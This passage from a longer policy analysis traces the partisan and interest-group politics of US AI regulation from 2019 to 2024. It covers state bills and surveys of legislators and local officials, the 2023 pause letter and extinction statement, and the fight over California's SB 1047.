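Political scientists call policy areas such as criminal justice or insurance "subsystems", each with its own lobbyists, experts and recurring disputes. AI can fit into many of them, so a bill's supporters can place the issue wherever it will meet the least resistance, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

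Idaho's HB 118 of 2019 shows all four triggers. The bill dealt with software that assesses the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first defined the problem as racial bias. In committee, Representative Hartgen disputed that the tools were biased. A lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys said that the existing bail system was the real injustice and that the bill would obstruct bail reform. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then changed his argument and said the main concern was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor.

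The policy tool changed along with the problem. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and legislators argued over whether anyone could prove this. An amendment removed that requirement but kept a duty to open the documents behind the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

The American Bail Coalition, a trade body for companies that insure bail, was the most active stakeholder. Its director helped to draft the bill and testified for it. Bail insurers lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and risk assessment software was meant to make such releases easier. So a long-established industry had a financial reason to ask a Republican legislature to regulate a newer one.

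A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This caught the attention of legislators who had opposed the bill. They could now treat it as a question of how the state uses software and set aside their disagreements about crime. The bill had narrowly got out of committee, but the legislature passed it unanimously.

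No one can tell which of these changes won the votes, because they came at almost the same time. The simplest explanation may be that the bill had become weaker. Comparing the other four bills helps a little, since they vary in different ways.

| Bill | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | Tell job applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviews a video interview | Bipartisan |
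| Illinois HB 53 (2021) | Report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | A small block of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado SB 169 (2021) | Insurers test their pricing for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado SB 113 (2022) | Pause new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Some Republican support |

In Illinois, the policy area stayed the same, but the problem being addressed changed from privacy to race, and the requirement changed from notice to reporting. Republican opposition then appeared, even though the reporting requirement carried no penalties.

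In Colorado, more Republicans voted for the facial recognition law than for the insurance law, even though the facial recognition law was stricter. This suggests that Republicans were not simply objecting to strong rules. The difference may reflect which groups took part in the debates. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill or wanted it heavily amended, and on the other side were twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. Only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, one from a security trade body and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little experience of lobbying. Six academics supported the bill, and the police chiefs' association also wanted a pause on new purchases. Republicans may have been following organised business. If so, their support for AI rules would end once AI companies learned to organise.

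Jacobson and colleagues chose five bills that all became law, which probably makes early AI politics look more harmonious than it was. States introduced nearly 150 AI bills in this period. Of the 19 AI measures that passed, most promoted AI, studied it or built up state expertise, and only six created new regulation. The researchers preferred enacted laws because these leave a fuller record of debates and votes. But a bill that splits the parties can pass only where one party has enough votes to pass it alone, as Democrats did in Colorado. Elsewhere it fails, perhaps without a hearing, and is left out of the sample.

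### The legislators who answered

Jacobson and colleagues also emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices, just under 2%, completed it, and a staff member may have answered for some of them. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. The sample was close to the full population in sex and length of service, but its views of AI may not have been typical, since offices that answered an email about AI policy were probably more interested in it than most. The share who wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait, 65%, may well be too high for legislators as a whole.

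The small sample also weakens the claim that the parties agreed. Only about 43 of the offices were Democratic and 84 Republican. With groups of that size, the survey would miss a true gap of 15 percentage points more than half the time. The study reports no significant party difference on whether to regulate now, which could mean that the parties agreed or that the survey was too small to detect a moderate disagreement.

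Some partisan gaps were large enough to detect anyway. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred that the government monitor and encourage companies without formally regulating them. They were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own expertise in AI. Yet similar shares of both parties, 70% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats, called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

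### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey that found the same division. It covered 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. The first round took place months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table shows the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI.

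| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| 2023 | 84% | 68% | 16 points |

The gap in 2022 is far too large to be due to chance. It is also close to the 29-point gap among state legislators on formal regulation, which makes the legislators' result more believable despite that survey's poor response rate. Republicans were less willing to have the government regulate AI well before the party differences that surveys have recorded since 2025.

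The gap seems to have come from older policy disagreements. Democratic and Republican officials expected broadly similar effects from AI but differed over what to do about them, especially on policies the parties had fought over for years. On a five-point scale, Republican support was about 1.7 points lower than Democratic support for a universal basic income, but only about 0.6 points lower for rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Hatz and colleagues found no significant party difference on stricter data privacy rules.

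Republican support then rose by 25 points in a year, while Democratic support rose by 9. The gap between the parties may not really have narrowed, because the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant and different people answered in each round. Fear may have contributed to the overall rise. The share of officials who expected AI's effects by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, although that question was also part of an experiment on wording. Their expectations of particular harms, such as lost jobs or more surveillance, didn't change measurably.

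### Agreement when little was at stake

Early supporters of AI rules probably saw little to lose. In both rounds of the local survey combined, 57% of officials thought it unlikely that their own government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and over half felt too poorly informed to make any. An official in that position can support regulation without imagining that it would burden anyone she knows. The Illinois interview law passed out of its House committee with no debate, and two of the three witnesses who registered support represented the Chamber of Commerce. Employers only had to notify applicants, so they could treat the law as the state's permission to go on using AI, which worried Representative Flowers, a Democrat.

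Jacobson and colleagues call this a possible "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a step towards strong ones, while Republicans accepted them hoping to prevent anything stronger. This explanation fits Illinois well, where the agreement began to break down once a Democratic-led legislature took the next step. But it fits the facial recognition law badly, because the Republicans who voted for that law accepted a real restriction on the police.

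The worry about AI was probably sincere, since Republicans expressed it as readily as Democrats and had no party line to repeat. The parties had never agreed on formal government regulation, and neither had settled how it would treat rules aimed at the companies building the most capable models. None of the five laws dealt with those models or with catastrophic harm. The closest question in the state survey was about requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. About 45% of offices ticked this as legislation they would support, again with no detectable gap between the parties. Offices that left the box blank may have been opposed or may not have thought about it.

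## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the camps that formed around them

None of those five state laws dealt with catastrophic harm, which became a subject of public debate in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and followed it in March with GPT-4, a more capable model. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. By the autumn, researchers and investors were arguing as much about whose interests the warnings served as about whether they were true.

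### The letter and the statement

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs didn't agree quickly, it urged governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would affect only a very small group of developers and would not affect products already on sale. The letter also asked, in a passage that the futurist Gerd Leonhard reposted, whether machines should spread propaganda, take over all jobs or eventually replace people.

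More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and the total later passed 30,000. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before its release and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. Even genuine signers could have little to give up. Stability AI had no model to rival GPT-4, so Mostaque was mostly asking other companies to stop.

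The Center for AI Safety released its statement on 30 May. The 22-word statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. Supporters from outside the industry included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu.

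One stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was to show everyone how many experts were worried about extinction from AI. The statement didn't propose any rules, so the three chief executives could sign it without accepting limits on their own companies. That makes their signatures weak evidence of what laws they would have supported.

According to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public judges risk, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is hard to say how much of this the two texts caused, since millions of people were trying ChatGPT in the same months.

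### Americans who disagreed with the statement

In a first survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans polled agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey of a new sample, in which 31.2% disagreed and people were asked to explain their answers in their own words. The researchers sorted the dissenters' comments by theme. A comment could fit more than one theme, and the last column below converts each theme's share into a share of everyone surveyed.

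| Theme | Share of dissenters | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% | 2% |

Many dissenters objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than to the idea that AI is dangerous. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others thought climate change was more urgent, and younger dissenters were more likely than older ones to put other problems first (43.3% versus 27.8%). Some of these people might still support a law on AI safety. Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other threats could provoke a backlash, but its data can't show this. Testing it would require an experiment that varies the message.

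Two rarer themes were that fears of AI come from science fiction and that AI has no physical body. None of the eight themes concerned the signatories' motives or the power that regulators might gain. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that ordinary people who rejected the statement disagreed about the risk or its importance and weren't reacting to a threat from the people behind it, though people seldom give group loyalty as their reason for an opinion, even when it is one. The sample of dissenters was also small. It had roughly 330 people, inferred from two people making up 0.6% of it, so the larger percentages could be off by about five points.

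### The objection that extinction distracts from present harms

Some researchers who worked on AI's present harms attacked the pause letter within days. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but thought its talk of powerful digital minds was itself harmful. They argued that such talk encourages people to trust what chatbots tell them and shifts responsibility from companies to the systems they build. They also argued that companies were still exploiting workers, taking other people's data and gathering power.

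The group wanted more regulation than the industry faced at the time. Companies would have to disclose their training data and model designs, and would be accountable for what their products generate. The group agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders shouldn't make such decisions, but it didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. It wanted the people AI already affects, including migrants, artists and gig workers, to have a say.

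A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, which the AI Now Institute has excerpted, made a similar complaint about expertise, quoting the institute's director, Amba Kak, who said that tech leaders' letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Bender put the point about distraction more bluntly in a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to draw attention away from their own practices.

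The Future of Life Institute replied that it also considered discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power serious problems, and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act. The letter had raised questions about propaganda and lost jobs, so the critics exaggerated when they claimed that it addressed none of the existing harms, though its main demand did concern models that nobody had built yet.

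### Testing the objection on the public

If talk of extinction distracts people, reading about it should make them less worried about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments, with the hypotheses and planned analyses published in advance. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

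Each experiment assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

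As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
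| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only one of these changes, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, went in the direction the critics feared. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and that many tests will produce a few striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, which was precise enough to make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

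This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or misinformation. It is little evidence about the attention of lawmakers, which was a large part of the critics' complaint. A survey respondent can rate every harm nine out of ten, but a legislative committee has to divide limited time between topics such as rogue AI and hiring software. Reading five headlines is also different from following a year of news coverage. A researcher could test the objection on lawmakers by comparing the hearings and bills devoted to each kind of harm before and after the warnings. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 doesn't fit the objection well, since it dealt with both powerful models and discrimination, though nobody knows what it would have contained without the warnings.

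### The objection that rules would create a cartel

Some investors feared that the warnings would lead to too much regulation. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funds technology companies, made this case in June 2023 in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen (2023) compared supporters of AI rules to the Baptists and bootleggers of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was harmful, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because they could profit from it. He cast sincere believers in AI catastrophe as the Baptists and large companies as the bootleggers.

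Andreessen expected regulation to produce "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and open-source competitors (Fudzilla, 2023). He argued on a podcast the next month that anyone entering the business would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" (Fortune, 2023). Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, made the same charge of regulatory capture in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. In the same column, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, called licences for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

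The cartel argument can hold even if safety advocates are honest, so it is harder to dismiss than the claim that they invented the danger. It applies well to licensing but poorly to the two texts of 2023. The pause would have stopped only the leading companies and given everyone behind them six months to catch up, and the statement didn't ask for any rule. Andreessen also had money at stake, since his firm invests in startups that would have to pay for a licence. That gives him a motive but doesn't make him wrong, and the same is true of the companies he accused and of Anthropic, which was later accused by name.

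The *Nature* editorial also argued that doomsday talk benefits technology companies, but by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating the industry. Andreessen, by contrast, expected the warnings to bring in rules that suit large companies. Both effects could occur at once if companies won a licensing system for future models while avoiding limits on the products they already sell.

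### Andreessen's list of enemies

Andreessen's second text that year, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), went much further than the argument about cartels. It appeared in October and ran to 5,200 words, with 113 uses of the phrase "We believe" (Fortune, 2023). One section lists enemies, which Andreessen describes as bad ideas rather than bad people. The list, reproduced in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), includes existential risk, tech ethics, trust and safety, sustainability, social responsibility and risk management. He considers all of these part of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and life.

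The list groups existential risk with tech ethics, even though their supporters had spent the spring attacking each other. In intergroup threat theory, the manifesto describes a symbolic threat to the values of people who build things, while the June essay mostly described a realistic threat to their businesses. Someone who believed both would perceive both kinds of threat, the combination that provoked the most hostility in Stephan's experiment on immigrants. The manifesto shows how one prominent investor wanted his readers to see their opponents, but not how many founders agreed or whether it changed anyone's view of a rule.

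It also contains a serious argument against delay. Andreessen thinks AI could prevent many deaths, for example from car crashes and pandemics, so he calls slowing it down "a form of murder", as 404 Media reported. To use made-up numbers, if AI would save a million lives a year, a safety rule that delayed it by one month would lead to about 83,000 deaths. If the rule also reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive, on average. In this example, the rule would save more lives than the delay lost as long as it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 100,000.

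Andreessen would put the reduction far below that, because he thinks the danger isn't real. In the June essay he wrote that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Many people who fear AI would answer that it doesn't need to be alive to be dangerous. People could have this disagreement about risk without calling anyone an enemy. Axios thought he would have had a powerful case if he had argued only about the harm done by delay. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who considers himself a techno-optimist, objected in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* to treating people who recognise the risks as the enemy.

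Andreessen also wrote in the June essay that the greatest risk of all was that China would come to dominate AI, and he wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. In the experiments by Veitch and colleagues, this fear of a rival group's AI made people more willing to tolerate the repeal of safety rules.

### Doomers, accelerationists and ethicists

By the end of 2023, people in these arguments were labeling each other. Supporters of "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, want AI developed as fast as possible and think that most safety regulation does harm. They chose this label themselves and called their opponents "decels", for decelerationists. "Doomer", for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, was mostly a name that opponents used. "AI ethics" was already the name of a research field, but it came to stand for one side of a dispute.

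A label can transfer distrust from one person to a whole group. TheWrap's column grants that "Doomers" may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but then brings up Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who took billions while claiming to support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with available money and time. Because many people worried about extinction have ties to that movement, the column recommends treating them with similar suspicion. His fraud is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, though it might be a reason to look harder at who funds the warnings.

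Ordinary words could also mark a person's side. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas point out in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (2024) that "near-term" can make people who work on discrimination seem short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters people who work on extinction risk. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a wrongful arrest caused by biased software isn't a safety problem. A newcomer who used one of these words might signal an allegiance without meaning to.

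The two groups' grievances, as the paper describes them, also resemble the threats in intergroup threat theory. Ethics researchers feared losing funding and influence to the people worried about extinction, which is a realistic threat. They also resented having their work dismissed as "pet issues", which is closer to a symbolic one. Safety researchers complained that critics called them alarmist or compared their views to a religion instead of answering their arguments. Bristow and colleagues took much of this from news articles, blogs and social media posts, where angry people are probably overrepresented. They didn't measure how many researchers felt this way, or whether the resentment made anyone oppose a rule.

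### What ethics and safety researchers disagreed about

Bristow and colleagues call the split between the two groups a false binary. Both groups generally don't trust technology companies to regulate themselves, and they support many of the same policies. Some people worry about both kinds of harm, and others, such as open-source developers and libertarians, belong to neither group. Both groups also included people on the political left and right, so in 2023 and 2024 the split didn't follow party lines.

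But the groups did have real disagreements, mainly about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Safety researchers generally think that developers will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control, unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Ethics researchers consider this very unlikely for the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. Many of their other disputes follow from this one, including those over how urgent the problem is and how much money it deserves. It also affects how they see each other, because people who find the danger absurd more easily suspect that those who warn of it have another motive.

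Safety researchers and ethics researchers also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone equally, including future generations, so they give great weight to a disaster that would kill everybody. Ethics researchers tend to put already disadvantaged people first. More evidence about AI wouldn't settle that difference, since two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about which harm a legislature should address first.

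The pause letter called for audits, and Gebru and her colleagues wanted disclosure. Both measures would let outsiders check what companies do, so a bill that combined them might attract both groups. The groups would find it harder to agree on which harms the bill should cover. A law limited to catastrophic risks, like the Illinois act, does nothing for a gig worker whose pay an algorithm has cut. An ethics researcher could reasonably object to such a law for that reason, without any hostility towards the people who wrote it.

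## California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill of this kind that dealt only with catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that the state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May. The final votes in August were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Some of the loudest opposition came from founders, investors and academics whom the bill exempted, which makes the case a real example of the puzzle about the Chicago founder.

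### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training both used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener (2024) noted in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations. The bill would therefore not have applied to any model on the market in July 2024.

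The bill aimed to prevent severe harms, including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

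An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Penalties would be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would apply only if the violation led to death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. In an open letter that May, Wiener (2024) stressed that nobody would need a licence to train or release a model.

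### What the August amendments removed

Wiener weakened the bill in August, partly on Anthropic's advice. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes him as saying the changes addressed the industry's core concerns. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compares the versions, and the table gives the main differences.

| Subject | Before August | Final bill |
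|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by the attorney general | Possible for negligent safety practices before any harm | Only once critical harm is imminent or has happened |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models with a narrower role |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", a long-established legal standard |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
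| Shutdown | Any covered model, on one reading | Only models the developer controls |

The first row slightly simplifies the final text, which ties the large penalties to actual or imminent harm but lists court orders separately, without that condition. The attorney general might therefore still have been able to ask a judge to stop a violation early. Even so, the change took away much of the state's power to punish carelessness before anyone got hurt.

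### Supporters, opponents and the firms the bill covered

Economic Security California and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of modern AI, supported it because they thought advanced models might cause catastrophes. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article on the bill.

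The companies likely to be covered by the bill were divided. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Anthropic and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as cautious supporters. Meta argued that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate instead, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it wasn't certain. These companies would have borne similar costs, so cost alone can't explain why they disagreed. However, Anthropic had got many of the changes it asked for, which made the bill easier for it to accept.

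The bill would have imposed no duties on many of its opponents. Y Combinator organised a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li thought the bill would harm American innovation. She also ran a startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Startup employees, academics and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz signed the *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto.

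Party loyalty explains little of the dispute over SB 1047. A Democrat wrote the bill, a Democratic legislature passed it and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, had asked him to veto it, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren and two other signers from Silicon Valley had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms in trade groups that opposed the bill, including donations from those firms' employees. Lawmakers from Silicon Valley would hear from technology workers even without the donations, so the donations don't show why the three opposed the bill.

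The debate certainly involved group hostility. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the fight between safety experts and venture capitalists reminded him of the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is". But Musk endorsed the bill a month after publicly insulting Wiener, so his dislike of Wiener didn't determine his position on it.

The amendments made the bill cheaper to comply with and gave the state less power, so the response to them offers a rough test of why opponents objected. Anthropic became more favorable to the bill, but few of the others did. In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the legislature for the changes but still objected to the bill's "underlying construct". Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements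 premature. These opponents may have objected to any regulation of AI models themselves, as opposed to particular uses of them, in which case softer penalties wouldn't have changed their position. Or they may have had little reason to compromise while a veto was still possible.

### Liability for modified open models

The developer of an open model can't control what happens to it after release. Brookings cites evidence that someone can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. This raises the question of whether Meta could be liable if it released the weights of a covered model and a terrorist modified it.

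SB 1047 would have required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified copies posed an unreasonable risk, and to consider in its testing what others might do to the model after training. A developer that found its model could help someone build a biological weapon might have had to keep the weights private, since others could remove any safeguard after release. The final text is awkwardly drafted on this point. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the cheap modifications that worried people most. But the duty to test for such changes covered fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards regardless of cost.

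Supporters replied that existing negligence law already applied to reckless releases. That makes the added burden smaller, but the bill also gave the attorney general new penalties. The burden that critics objected to was therefore real, though only for models dangerous enough to help cause a catastrophe, and supporters considered it the purpose of the law.

Li's claim that the shutdown duty would end open-source AI was weaker. Wiener had amended the bill in June to limit the duty to copies that a developer controlled. But Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out in early August that the bill's definition of a shutdown still mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. The last amendments fixed this drafting mistake by adding a few words.

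### The claim that developers could go to prison

Y Combinator misread the bill when it warned in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Before August, the bill required a company officer to describe a model's risks under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an officer who sincerely judged a model safe and turned out to be wrong would have committed no crime.

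The fear had a source in the bill's February version, which would have required a developer to determine that a model had no hazardous capability, with a margin for later modifications, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, said that nobody could account for such capabilities before training. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute went further, claiming that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. Caltech researchers made a similar complaint, but the bill's text at the time specified that its standard did not mean full or practical certainty.

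Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully. It conceded that perjury requires knowledge of the facts, but said officers would have to swear to guesses about the size of remote dangers. It argued that their lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the statements useless. That harm is plausible, but much smaller than prison for an honest mistake.

Wiener's reply wasn't wholly accurate either. His July letter told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but according to Brookings, the bill at that stage allowed lawsuits before any harm. The August amendments deleted the perjury clause, so by September the prison claim had no basis in the text. But Lengerich and others had talked to Wiener's office early on, and they went public because they felt it wasn't taking their community's concerns to heart. Deleting the clause couldn't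 fix this distrust of the lawmakers, which would be a reason to suspect even a well-drafted clause.

### Harm to start-ups

Y Combinator's founders could have answered the simplest version of this objection by reading the thresholds. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the thresholds protected start-ups less than they seemed to. Its letter made three claims, and none of them holds up well against the text:

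- Many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million. But a company could raise that much and spend far less on computing for any one model. The American Prospect reported that $100 million exceeded the estimated training cost of every known model.
- Three existing models had already passed 3 × 10^25 operations. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Developers had trained these three from scratch, and none had reached 10^26.
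- Anyone who modified a covered model in any way would come under the law. But the bill defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds, and the safety duties fell on developers.

A start-up could still suffer indirectly. If Meta stopped releasing its best models, companies building on them would have to pay for a closed model or use a worse open one. A court order against a large developer might also cut off its customers' access to a model. These effects gave the exempt companies a material reason to object, though nobody estimated how large they would be. The founders may also have already shared the distrust of regulation that Broockman and colleagues had found in their survey of technology entrepreneurs.

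### The fear of where the law would lead

Some opponents worried more about what might follow SB 1047 than about the bill itself. They pointed out that fixed thresholds become outdated. Andreessen Horowitz recalled that in the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" under limits that would now cover a smartphone. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold every year from 2027. The agency might also have issued nonbinding guidance that courts would treat as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

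The bill would also have established the principle that governments can regulate a technology's development, whereas Andreessen Horowitz noted that they usually regulate technology after companies start selling it to consumers. Once a long political fight has created a regulator, a short amendment may be enough to extend its powers.

A founder could reasonably expect the rules to reach her one day, mainly because the supporters' own reasoning implied wider rules. If a model is dangerous because of what it can do, and ever cheaper models can do the same things, a consistent supporter will eventually want to cover the cheaper models. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he faulted it for leaving them out. The legislature later wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might need legislation too.

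There are good answers to this argument. Under the final bill, only the legislature, not the agency, could lower the $100 million floor. The floor would exempt more models as computing got cheaper. If prices halved, a training run of 10^26 operations that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million and fall outside the law. Every major amendment in 2024 also narrowed the bill. A founder could accept SB 1047 and fight a broader law if anyone proposed one.

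On balance this fear was reasonable, and a better objection than the claims about prison or about start-ups being covered. But no wording in the bill could have removed it, since a legislature can't bind its successors. That may be another reason the amendments won over so few opponents. Interest and threat are also as hard to tell apart here as they were for the Chicago founder, since both would be reactions to a law that doesn't exist yet.

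### Polls with opposite results

Both sides claimed the public agreed with them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, polled 1,000 Californians in July 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted an August survey of 1,005 likely voters by the polling firm Bold Decision. In September, AIPI polled 1,018 likely voters, using questions it wrote with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation.

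| Poll | Support | Oppose | Neutral or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Bold Decision, August | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | 62% | 25% | About 13% |

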